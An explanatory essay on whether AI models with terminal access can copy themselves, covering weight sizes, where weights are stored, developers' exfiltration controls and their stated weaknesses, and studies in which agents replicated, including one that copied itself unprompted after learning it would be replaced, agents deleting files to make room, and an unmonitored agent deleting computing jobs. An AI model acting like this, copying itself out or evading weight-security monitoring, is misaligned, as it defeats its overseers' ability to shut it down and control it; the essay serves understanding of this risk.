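# Self-replication of AI models through terminal access: what copying takes and what a copy could do

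## What an AI model consists of and what a terminal lets it do

Self-replication means that an AI model produces a working copy of itself without human help. Most of the research concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a very long list of numbers stored in one or a few files, which a computer can copy like any others. Many models can now also operate a terminal, a text window for typing commands that read, write, copy and run files on a computer. People often conclude from these two facts that a model with a terminal could easily copy itself.

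Self-replication is a concern mostly because it could make a model harder to shut down. If a model runs in one place, its operator can switch it off. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, point out that stopping an agent that spreads on its own would require disabling every copy. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, estimate that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens.

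### The claim and the objection

A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model responds. An instance is one running process of a model, and many instances can share the same weights. An agent is a model plus software that turns its output into actions. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) states that an agent with access to a console, or terminal, and to the computer's files could copy its own weights file and then start a second instance from the copy. The paper comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers.

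The objection is that AI models cannot evolve by being copied, because copying never produces a working variant for natural selection to act on. On this view, perfect copying makes every descendant identical to the first, while any errors change a finely adjusted set of numbers and stop the copy from working.

Hintze explicitly endorses the first half. Darwinian evolution requires reproduction, heritable variation (differences between copies that pass on to the copies they make) and differences in reproductive success. An exact copy of a weight file introduces no variation. Hintze's experiments with tiny models give the second half some support, because most random changes broke the replicator. However, the same paper describes other ways of reproducing in which some variants survive.

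The claim and the objection are compatible, because the claim is about whether copies can come into existence and the objection is about whether they could change over the generations. A computer worm, which Zhou and Freeman define as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input, can spread very widely while every copy stays the same. So the objection, even if accepted in full, is a reason to think that copies won't get better at copying through natural selection, but not that there will be few of them.

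### The parts of a working agent

The one-sentence claim also leaves unclear what "itself" refers to. A weight file does nothing on its own. In the experiments by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a complete copy had four parts: the weights, the software that runs them, the harness and the prompt.

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and the software that does it is usually called inference software. It loads the weights into a processor's memory, takes in text, and does an enormous amount of multiplication to produce a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It also needs a few small files that describe how the weights fit together and how to split text into tokens.

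The harness is ordinary software that passes the model's output to tools such as a terminal and returns the results to the model. Without a harness, a model can write about copying files but cannot copy them.

An agent also has instructions and any notes it has saved, all in plain text. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, uses a handful of text files to set out how an agent should behave. One of them covers the agent's personality, values and style of communication, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. The agent's weights may be the same ones that thousands of other people use.

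Published definitions differ slightly on which of these parts they include. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment (roughly, the supporting software the code needs). Air and colleagues add the prompt. Without it, the new instance can still answer questions, but it has no task and no record of what the first one was doing. In their longest experiment, each agent forwarded the original prompt to its copy, which then continued the same task.

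*Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, describes the reverse case, in which agents of the OpenClaw type could spread by copying only their text files while relying on a model that runs elsewhere. This is far easier than moving the weights, but the copy depends more on outside resources. Whether it counts as self-replication depends on what one takes the agent to be. *Persona self-replication experiment*, a LessWrong post, lists five candidates for the "self" (the instance, the weights, the persona, the lineage and the whole system with its supporting software), each of which gives a different notion of self-replication.

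The claim about terminals concerns a model's weights, so the relevant kind of copy is what researchers call a replica, a separate running instance that has its own copy of the weights and answers requests without the original. Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose weights stay on their providers' machines, so the two models installed working copies of a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Those runs measured skill at setting up a replica, but neither model replicated itself.

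### How a model's text becomes a command

Hintze points out that a language model cannot normally read its own weights. The weights produce the output, but the output doesn't show the model what they are, so the model can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. With a terminal, it can instead run a command to copy the files that store its weights, if it has access to them.

Suppose somebody asks an agent how much space is left on a disk. The harness sends the model text containing the instructions, the question and a description of the available tools. The inference software runs the weights on that text, and the output includes a request, in an agreed format, that names the terminal tool and the command to run. The harness recognises the format and passes the command to the terminal. The operating system (the software that manages the computer's files and programs) runs the command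 and returns text, which the harness adds to the conversation before calling the model again. The model's next output might be an answer or another command. An agent that works for hours repeats this loop hundreds of times.

Copying a weight file would use the same loop. The operating system does the duplicating, and it treats the file as a string of digits, just as it would a photo. No human or machine involved has to understand what the numbers mean, which is the strongest argument for the word "trivially".

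This takes little equipment. According to the log published in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan et al., 2024), the agent in an early experiment had only two tools. One ran a command in a terminal, and the other collected the output of commands that took a long time to finish, which is useful when files are tens of gigabytes. The researchers then asked the agent to start another instance of itself on the same machine.

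A harness can ask a human to approve each command before it runs, and some do this by default. Air and colleagues turned that step off for their experiments. Commands also run with the permissions of one user account on one computer, so they are limited to the files that account can open. Users reach a hosted model over a network while its weights stay with the provider, so the terminal and the weights are usually on different computers.

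### How large the file is

The size of a weight file is simple arithmetic. Each weight is one parameter, and people describe models by how many parameters they have. If a model has $N$ parameters and stores each with $b$ bits, then

$$\text{size in bytes} = N \times \frac{b}{8}$$

because a byte is eight bits. A common choice is 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. A model with 27 billion parameters then takes up 54 billion bytes, or 54 gigabytes (GB).

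| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The smallest of these would fit on almost any phone. The trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes up about one terabyte, which would fill the drive of many laptops.

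Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, as the table shows from left to right. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16, so quantising a model means rounding every weight to one of a much smaller set of values. The software rounds weights in small groups and stores a scaling number for each group, so that the few available values cover that group's range. These scaling numbers make real files slightly larger than the formula predicts.

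The rounding usually reduces quality somewhat, but the model usually still works. For example, Hintze ran models of up to 30 billion parameters locally in 4-bit form. This is a small problem for the objection, since a quantised copy is inexact but still usable.

The hardware that Air and colleagues used gives a rough check on the formula. Their 27-billion-parameter model ran on a single graphics card with 80 GB of memory, which is enough for 54 GB of weights and leaves 26 GB for the text the model is working on. The 122-billion-parameter model ran on two such cards, with 160 GB between them. At 16 bits its weights would need 244 GB, so they can't have been in that form unless some of them sat in the computer's ordinary memory. The likely explanation is a quantised version at around 8 bits. (The "A10B" in that model's name means that it uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for any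 one token. This saves calculation, but the file still has to hold all 122 billion.)

### Four achievements that share a name

Papers and news reports use "self-replication" for at least four different achievements, and some of the disagreement about whether models can already do it comes from confusing these meanings.

Copying an AI model is like photocopying a binder that holds all of a bakery's recipes. The photocopying takes ten minutes, but opening a second bakery also takes premises, an oven, flour and someone to turn the oven on. To open a third without the owner's help, the second bakery would also need money and know-how that may not be in the binder. A chain of bakeries lasts only if new ones open at least as fast as old ones close.

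Duplicating a weight file is the photocopy. It leaves a second file on a disk, and the file does nothing until something runs it.

Most experiments test whether a model can start a replica, meaning a running copy of itself. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define self-replication as the autonomous creation of a running, separate copy with the same functionality, on a device that the system can access. They count installing and starting the model as a different step from transferring its files. Air and colleagues likewise record separately whether the weights arrived, whether the inference software started and whether the replica answered a request. Some agents in their tests started a replica by downloading the publicly available weights instead of copying the local file, which gives the same result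 for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download).

A model that copies itself still depends on an operating system, other people's software and electricity, so one might object that it hasn't really replicated *itself*. Hintze replies that no known organism would pass that test. Viruses use their host's machinery, and humans need a mate and amino acids that their bodies can't make. This seems right as a point about what "self-replication" means, but the dependence still matters in practice because a copy may not find everything it needs.

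The third achievement is a replica that makes another replica. Air and colleagues treat this as a stricter criterion and report it separately. In their main results, a run counts as a success once the replica responds, even if it never copies anything. In most of their runs, the researchers' own software launched the replica on its next target, and only in some did the agents continue the chain without it.

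Last comes a population that persists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) builds something close to this into its definition of autonomous replication, which includes spreading across computing infrastructure and adapting to obstacles as well as making copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states the condition for persistence as a race between two rates:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

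Here $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ is the rate at which new copies start and $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ is the rate at which people or automatic systems remove them. If the surviving copies start two new ones a week and administrators remove three, the population dies out, even if every copy works perfectly and could make another.

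## Whether a terminal can reach the model's own weights

A model can't see its own weights while it runs, so it can copy them only if its terminal can open the files that hold them. That depends largely on which computer the terminal is on. *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that the phrase "the machine that the AI agent is running on" mixes up three jobs: running the weights, running the harness, and carrying out the agent's commands. In an AI company's data centre, separate systems will almost surely do these jobs, probably on separate physical machines. A hobbyist may run all three on one computer.

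### A model that runs on its user's own computer

Suppose someone downloads a model with 27 billion parameters and sets up the inference software, the harness and the terminal on one workstation. The inference software has to open the weight file to load the model. If the terminal runs under the same account, it can open the file too. This step can fairly be called trivial, since it doesn't require breaking into anything.

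People run many models this way. Hintze, for example, locally ran small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Larger models need expensive graphics cards, but the arrangement is the same.

A local model's terminal can't always access the weights. A user can put the terminal in a sandbox, an isolated environment that exposes only the files a task needs. The inference software can also run under a different account or on another computer in the same building.

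The agent also has to find the files. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B were on the machine where the agent started. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the agent gained full control of the target computer in 64% of runs but located its own model files in only 26%. This was the largest drop in the process, and it occurred when one agent handed the job to a second. The handover probably contributed more to the drop than any difficulty in finding a very large file. Claude Opus 4.6 worked without a handover and produced a working replica of the same Qwen model in 81% of runs, so it must have found or downloaded the weights at least that often.

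### A model that a company hosts

Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's main GPT models and Google's Gemini are all hosted. For these, the terminal and the weights are normally in different places.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for example, runs on the user's computer and exchanges prompts and outputs with the model over the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude's weights are not stored on the user's computer, so an agent could search every file there without finding them. Redwood Research says that a Claude agent on a laptop could in theory try to hack into Anthropic's data centre, but would have no advantage over any other outside hacker.

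Even when the provider supplies the terminal, it can be separate from the machines that run the weights. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes a service that runs agents for customers. An early version kept the harness and the workspace for Claude's code together. Anthropic later separated them, partly so that a crash would not wipe out a session and partly to keep access credentials away from code that Claude had written. The commands now run in a disposable sandbox, which the harness treats like any other tool.

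Test environments are similar. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a configuration error in another company's test environment gave them internet access. These were serious failures, but breaking into an unrelated computer doesn't bring a hosted model any closer to its own weights.

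People can also use a model without having its files. In April 2026, contractors obtained a key that let them send requests to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights.

In 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, and Greenblatt and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, gave models a chance to copy files they had been told were their own weights. Some of the models sometimes tried, but the files were stand-ins, so no model copied its real weights.

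Later findings are mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the tested models attempted self-replication when they were under operational pressure with access to a computing cluster. RepliBench, from the same year, measured whether models could extract weights, not whether they would. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had no coherent hidden goals that would lead it to try. The company thought an attempt would most likely be an extreme workaround, with the model hitting an obstacle during a long task and finding it useful to run a copy elsewhere.

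### A model whose weights anyone can download

An agent based on an open-weight model can download the same weights from a public website, so it doesn't need access to the file it is running from. Any computer with an internet connection and enough disk space will do. In experiments by Air and colleagues, the agents that downloaded Qwen weights this way found them on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, without any suggestion from the researchers. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

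Hosting an open-weight model on a remote server does little to stop it from being copied. If a company offers Qwen over a network, a customer's terminal can't open the company's copy of the weights, but the customer can download identical weights elsewhere. However, if the company has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) and hasn't released the result, the public weights are similar but not identical.

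Current open-weight models include Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and the Chinese model GLM 5.3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on rud.is, rates GLM 5.3 as about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. This is one person's opinion, and open-weight models have usually trailed the best hosted ones. But if it is even roughly right, company defences no longer protect the weights of every very capable model.

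The word "trivially" is therefore accurate for local and open-weight models, at least for obtaining the weights. A human could download the same files, so the model's own abilities hardly matter. For a hosted model, a terminal on a user's laptop is almost no help, and the claim becomes a much stronger one, that the model could defeat a company's security. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report calls leaking Mythos Preview's weights undetected "nontrivial" and says it would take considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems.

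### How developers protect hosted weights

Developers protect weights mainly because anyone who has them can run the model without the provider's safeguards. According to rud.is, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is more widely available and has broader classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would get the model without that screening.

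A hosted model is most likely to have a terminal near its own weights inside the company that made it. Employees there use these models as agents for research and engineering, and Redwood Research expects some of this research to require weights on the machine where an agent runs commands. Anthropic acknowledges in its April report that Mythos Preview occasionally gets relatively sensitive internal access.

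The August 2026 report, as rud.is summarises it, describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Automated monitoring did not cover any of the agents, so Anthropic found out from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. The incident shows that an agent can work unmonitored close to valuable systems, though it did not involve theft of weights.

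Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, mentions more than 100 security controls. ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is the company's name for a stricter set of safeguards. Most of the controls are ordinary good practice at any company with valuable secrets, but one depends on the enormous size of AI models' weight files.

This control limits how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. A reply as long as a novel is well under a megabyte of text, whereas Anthropic describes its weights as running to multiple terabytes. If $S$ is the size of the file and $r$ is the highest permitted rate of outgoing data, then copying the whole file out takes at least

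$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

As an example with invented numbers, copying two terabytes under a limit of one megabyte per second would take about 23 days. That delay gives security staff time to notice the unusual traffic and block it. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary, but expected them eventually to be tight enough that even an attacker deep in its systems would struggle to get the weights out before being detected.

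Anthropic's February 2026 risk report applies this reasoning to Claude Opus 4.6 itself. It argues that the limits would make it harder for the model to copy its weights out without permission, and that employees who watch for unusual traffic would be more likely to catch an attempt.

The same report lists nine other controls, several of which make it harder to get access. A second employee must approve requests to reach the weights, so one compromised person or account isn't enough. Staff log in with physical security keys, which protect against fake login pages, and only company-managed devices can connect to systems that hold weights. Stolen credentials are less useful because users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks.

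The remaining controls limit the damage if someone gets in. Employees' computers run only approved software, which blocks malware however it arrives. Storage rules stop anyone from saving weights outside the company's security perimeter. Barriers between parts of the network keep a break-in from spreading, and the company monitors centrally for suspicious patterns.

The servers that run a model for customers are harder to secure because they must both hold the weights and send out replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. A limit on volume works less well there because normal traffic is already heavy, so the paper proposes checking the replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) also aims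 to detect a compromised server that is leaking weights through its replies.

### How strong the protection is

Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections target most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. They don't cover nation-states with advanced attack methods or "sophisticated insiders", which the February report defines as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. According to rud.is, the August report adds that no leading AI developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers.

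The exclusion of insiders matters for self-replication because an AI agent that works inside the company and has access to such systems would be in much the same position as a sophisticated insider. It would already be past some of the controls against outside thieves, though others would still hinder it.

Anthropic's ratings of its safeguards have also become more cautious. In February 2026 it rated monitoring and related safeguards as a "moderate" protection against Opus 4.6 copying itself out and operating independently. Two months later, it rated both monitoring and weight security as "weak" against the same scenario for the more capable Mythos Preview. It still thought any single attempt was somewhat unlikely to succeed, and that a failed attempt would probably alert staff in time to add more defences. Much of its confidence came from its judgement that the model would not try.

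Outsiders can't fully check these ratings, so they have to take part of the argument on trust. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that the public version leaves out some details, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections, which is a sensible reason.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger thezvi (2026) is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. Anthropic's argument relies heavily on detection, and thezvi points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before a later review uncovered it. The case for catching a model on its first failed attempt depends on somebody noticing quickly, and the episode counts against that assumption. Anthropic could fairly reply that the error was in another company's test environment and has no bearing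 on the limits around the weights themselves.

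## Copying a model on the machine where it already runs

A model that can open its own weight files from a terminal might be able to use them to start a second running model. The simplest way to test this is on one machine, so the agent doesn't have to break into anything or send a huge file over the internet. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the main experiments of this kind and published them in December 2024 and March 2025.

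### The first experiment

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reports tests of two open-weight models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Xudong Pan and three colleagues told each model to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, left it to work alone, and reset the machine after every trial. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten.

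The researchers avoided hosted models because the original and the copy would both stop if the company switched off its server.

Neither model refused in any trial. In three of its trials, Llama lacked the knowledge to replicate itself. In one of these, it didn't account for the copy needing a running language model. It sometimes started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that its own model server was blocking the new one and shut it down, which also stopped the agent.

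Part of the gap between nine successes and five could be luck. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this big would turn up about one time in seven (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). The researchers suggest that Qwen did better because it explored its surroundings more, and they may be right.

### How little of the work was copying

The researchers also published a log of one successful Qwen trial, which took more than 30 steps and over 25 minutes. The agent spent eleven of its first twelve steps checking whether a network port (a numbered channel on which a program receives messages) was free. The usual tools were missing, and the short program the agent wrote instead kept failing because of syntax errors.

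Copying the folder took one step. The new agent then failed to start because it had no model server to connect to. Most of the remaining steps involved finding the right start-up program, replacing files and folders that were missing from the new location, and waiting for the weights to load into memory.

The timestamps make it unclear what the agent copied. The copying step took about a second, but Qwen's weights at 16 bits take up about 145 GB, far too much for an ordinary disk to duplicate in that time. The folder may have held only a link to the weights, in which case the trial produced a second running instance that loaded the same files as the original, not a second set of weights. Some file systems can also make near-instant copies by letting two files share the same stored data.

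### The larger study

The March 2025 study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, is a better test because the agent had to move its files into a separate environment. Pan and a larger team tested 32 open-weight models with between 1.7 billion and 123 billion parameters, again with ten trials each. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. (Some passages of the paper give the number as nine, but the abstract and the main results both give 11.)

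To count as a success, a trial had to produce a running, separate copy with the same functions. The researchers checked that the model and the harness were both running in the new environment, and a tester sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered. They didn't give the copy a set of tasks to compare it with the original. They argue that it has the same functions because the agent makes a precise copy, which seems fair, since the same weights in the same harness should have the same abilities.

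The copy counted as "separate" even though it ran on the same physical server as the original. Each ran in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and the copy had its own graphics card. The copy would have kept running if someone had shut down the original, but not if someone had unplugged the server.

The researchers divided the task into four stages and supplied something at each one.

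| Stage | What the agent had to do | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Log in to a service that then created the second container | The service's address and the login details |
| Transferring files | Move the weights and the harness into the container | A folder that held both |
| Starting the model | Install missing software, then find and run the start-up program with suitable settings | The start-up program and an incomplete list of the software it needed |
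| Starting the agent | Configure and launch the harness so that it could answer requests | The launch program |

The researchers also supplied the instruction to replicate and a harness that helped organise the model's work. At every step, the harness prompted the model to explain its current situation, list what it still lacked and what it had learned, and plan three steps ahead. In the 2024 log, the harness also added a reminder to "NEVER give up until you finish the task" to every message.

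The agents got no instructions for deploying themselves and had to work out the steps from the files in the folder. The paper prints a step-by-step procedure for a human who wants to copy the system, but the agents never saw it. The team also removed some necessary items from the software list to see whether the agents would notice.

The time limit was two hours for larger models and 40 minutes for smaller ones, representing the time a human supervisor might take to notice an escape. These limits depended mainly on how long the files took to transfer, so copying took up a good part of the allowed time. But it required very little skill, since in about 90% of cases the agent moved the whole folder with a single command.

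### Which models succeeded and where the others failed

Qwen2.5 32B and the November 2024 version of Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) did best, each succeeding in seven out of ten attempts. Qwen2.5 14B succeeded in three out of ten, and Pan and colleagues point out that a mid-range personal computer can run a model of that size.

Models with greater general ability tended to succeed more often. The researchers compared each model's success rate with its average score on LiveBench, a public set of tests that covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. The correlation was 0.69, so a straight-line relationship with the average score accounts for roughly half of the variation in success rate between models ($0.69^2 \approx 0.48$). No model with an average below about 39 ever succeeded. The paper singles out language and coding as the skills most closely tied to success, but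 their correlations (0.71 and 0.70) are barely higher than the overall figure, so this is weak evidence that those skills matter more than general ability.

Size alone did not determine how well a model did. Llama 3.3 70B got through 32% more of the task on average than Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size and five months older. Qwen2.5 32B needed fewer steps than Qwen2.5 72B.

Most of the obstacles were ordinary software installation problems. The researchers sorted them into three types: choosing the wrong command for the situation, running a suitable command before the environment was ready for it, and using the command incorrectly. Llama 3.3 70B overcame about 90% of the obstacles it met. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model that failed all ten trials, overcame about half the percentage that Mistral Large did.

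In one of its successful trials, Mistral Large overcame the kind of obstacles a junior system administrator deals with every day. It tried to start the model server but could not find the program for it. After fixing that, it guessed wrongly which file to run, read the file to see why, and searched the folder until it found the right one.

The 21 models that never succeeded were not necessarily incapable of it. If a model has a probability $p$ of succeeding in any one trial, the probability that it fails all ten is

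$$(1-p)^{10}$$

A model that would succeed one time in five has about an 11% chance of failing every attempt, so one or two of the models that failed might well have succeeded with more attempts. The tested models also date from January 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so their failures are poor evidence about what models can do now.

### When nobody asked for a copy

Both studies include extra scenarios meant to be more alarming. In 2024, Pan and colleagues added code that detected a shutdown signal and ordered the agent to replicate before it stopped. They also told an agent to copy itself and pass the same instruction to the copy. Both scenarios worked at least once, but the main text gives no success rates.

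In one of the 2025 experiments by Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B copied itself to another container without being explicitly asked to. The agent had read a file announcing that a new version would permanently replace it. Its instructions were to analyse the file and try to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade. The researchers interpret the copying as spontaneous self-replication caused by a conflict between the agent's long-term goal and what the humans wanted. But the humans had asked for continued operation, and a second copy is one fairly literal way to provide it, so a badly worded instruction explains the result at least as well as a wish to survive.

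In another scenario, the researchers made the target environment harder to use, for example by leaving too little disk space. The agent succeeded in part by deleting files already there. This seems more worrying than the shutdown case, because an agent could plausibly do the same on someone's real computer while pursuing a harmless task.

### Was the task trivial?

Some critics think these experiments show very little. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. The agents had ready-made start-up programs, direct access to their own files and permission to use the target, and the task consisted of about 30 steps of moving files, running programs and reading error messages. Air and colleagues also note that the agents had direct access to the target, which agents in their own experiments did not have.

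The description is accurate, but copying wasn't quite "trivial" for the models of the time. Two thirds of them never managed it, and Llama 3.1 sometimes left the language model out of its copy. The comparison with viruses is also imperfect. A virus follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas these agents worked out what was missing and fixed it, in ways that differed between trials.

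More importantly, the easier the task was, the better it supports the original claim that a model with a terminal could easily copy itself. That claim means the job is mostly routine file handling and software installation. The critics therefore agree with it for machines where the model can reach the files and there is room for a second instance.

The studies ran too few trials to reliably rank the better models against each other, since seven successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. But one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do the task, and 11 models succeeded at least once in the 2025 study.

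The weakest part of the papers is their comparison with the leading AI companies' tests. Pan and colleagues say they followed a similar protocol to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose stronger models had failed tests related to replication, but their own comparison shows that the tasks differed considerably. The companies asked models to set up a different, smaller model, in Google DeepMind's case on a rented cloud computer. OpenAI also rejected runs in which its model had quietly substituted an easier model for the one it was supposed to install. The Fudan agents started with a folder containing a working version of everything they needed, so their success doesn't show that Llama and Qwen were better at replication than OpenAI's o1.

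The researchers' explanation is that earlier tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities. This could be part of the reason, since a good harness makes a large difference. In the 2025 paper, they describe their harness as generic, with no special design for dangerous capabilities, but the project page, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, describes it as optimised to get the most out of the model. Separating the effect of the harness from that of the easier task would require running both models on both tests.

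### The "red line"

In AI policy, a red line is something that AI systems should never do or be able to do. Fudan University bases its claim that models have crossed one on earlier public statements, which it collects on the project page. In the most relevant statement, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists wrote that no AI system should be able to copy itself, including by making exact copies, without explicit human approval and assistance. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, agreed with Fudan that AI had crossed the line, and stressed that it hadn't taken a cutting-edge model to do so.

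This argument is good if the scientists' statement is taken literally, because the statement is about ability and makes no exception for easy cases. The models had human approval in the sense that a researcher had asked them to replicate, but they worked without help once they started, and nothing technical would have stopped them from taking the same steps for another reason.

The project page also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants to forbid even failed attempts at self-replication because they reveal unacceptable intent. The main Fudan experiments give no evidence of such intent, since an agent that copies itself on request shows only that it follows instructions.

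Other thresholds are much higher. At the time of the studies, OpenAI's "critical" level of risk included a model that could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, or get its own weights out past current security. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a similar threat in which an AI makes money, buys computing power, installs itself on it and changes its approach when a strategy fails. Pan and colleagues treated acquiring resources as a separate ability from self-replication and supplied the computer themselves. So the Fudan models crossed the line the scientists wrote down, but the experiments didn't test most of the abilities that make crossing it worrying. Pan and colleagues nevertheless warned in their 2024 paper that AI systems would form a species and collude against humans, which goes far beyond anything that happened in the trials.

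### Later tests

Later studies have mostly examined a different question instead of repeating the experiment. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) uses five tests to separate simple file copying from starting a process, keeping it running and copying to a neighbouring container. Eight models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and test. However, the tests involved copying an agent's code, not its weights. Several of the models were hosted, such as GPT-5, and the test environment had only about 1 GB of disk space, too little for the weights of any of them.

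Other researchers tested whether agents would replicate without being told to. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* draws this contrast with the Fudan work. Its tests gave agents ordinary operating problems, such as a heavily loaded service, without mentioning replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses a similar setup. Both place the agents in a cluster whose management software can start another copy of a service on request, so copying is even easier than in the Fudan experiments, and the tests focus on whether the agent chooses to do it.

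In one case from the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an outside process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service. The agent first requested more copies from the cluster. When those kept disappearing, it set up a new service with the same configuration. The software package's name suggests that the agent called its model over a network. If so, the cluster duplicated the agent's software but not its weights, so the new service was not a replica in the stricter sense.

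The most careful outside assessment of the 2025 Fudan study is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026). Three of them independently rated how well the study measured what it was meant to measure, how much of the subject it covered and how far its results would apply in the real world. They found the measurement reasonable and advised caution on the other two. On their scale, which rates the quality of evidence rather than probability, this makes the study "weakly plausible" evidence for autonomous replication.

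Uuk and colleagues rate autonomous replication as a whole lower, as "speculative", because RepliBench found models less capable than the Fudan study did. RepliBench tested a wide range of skills that an AI would need to replicate in the outside world, and models fell short on some of them. The Fudan study tested one complete job with the hardest parts removed. The two results are easier to reconcile than the rating suggests, because a model can complete the Fudan job without having all the skills RepliBench tested. Uuk and colleagues also considered only systems available up to mid-2025, and they warn that such assessments tend to lag behind the models.

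## Sending a copy to another machine

The Fudan agents never copied themselves to a different physical machine. To do that, an agent needs a machine it can reach over the network, permission to write files on it, enough free disk space and enough time.

### What the destination has to allow

A destination is reachable if it accepts connections from the agent's machine. A router or firewall (a filter on network traffic) blocks connections from unfamiliar machines to most home and office computers. Servers that run websites have to accept some connections, but usually only for particular services.

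Permission normally means an account on the destination that can write files and start programs. An agent may already have one. For example, an agent that maintains a company's servers has login details for them and copies files onto them as part of its job. An agent with money could rent a server. Without login details or money, it would have to break in. The difficulty of this step therefore depends mostly on what the agent's operator has given it.

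Disk space is a smaller problem. The larger of the two Qwen models used most often in these experiments takes up about 119 GB, which fits on most laptops, though many cheap rented servers have less storage than that.

Zhou and Freeman note that a copy of an open-weight model could also download its weights again instead of transferring them from the original machine. The agent then sends only some small files and a command, but the destination still has to download the full weights.

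### How long the transfer takes

Network companies quote speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. If a file has $S$ bytes and the connection carries $r$ bits per second, the transfer takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. The 119 GB that Air and colleagues give for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is 952 billion bits. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for a wired office network, the transfer takes 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, which is closer to home broadband, it takes 2.6 hours.

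| Size of the files | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 GB (27 billion parameters at 16 bits) | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 119 GB (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |
| 1 TB (1 trillion parameters at 8 bits) | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

These figures are best cases, because connections rarely run at full speed for hours and many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, 119 GB would take about 13 hours. An agent that sends copies to two machines at once has to split its connection between them.

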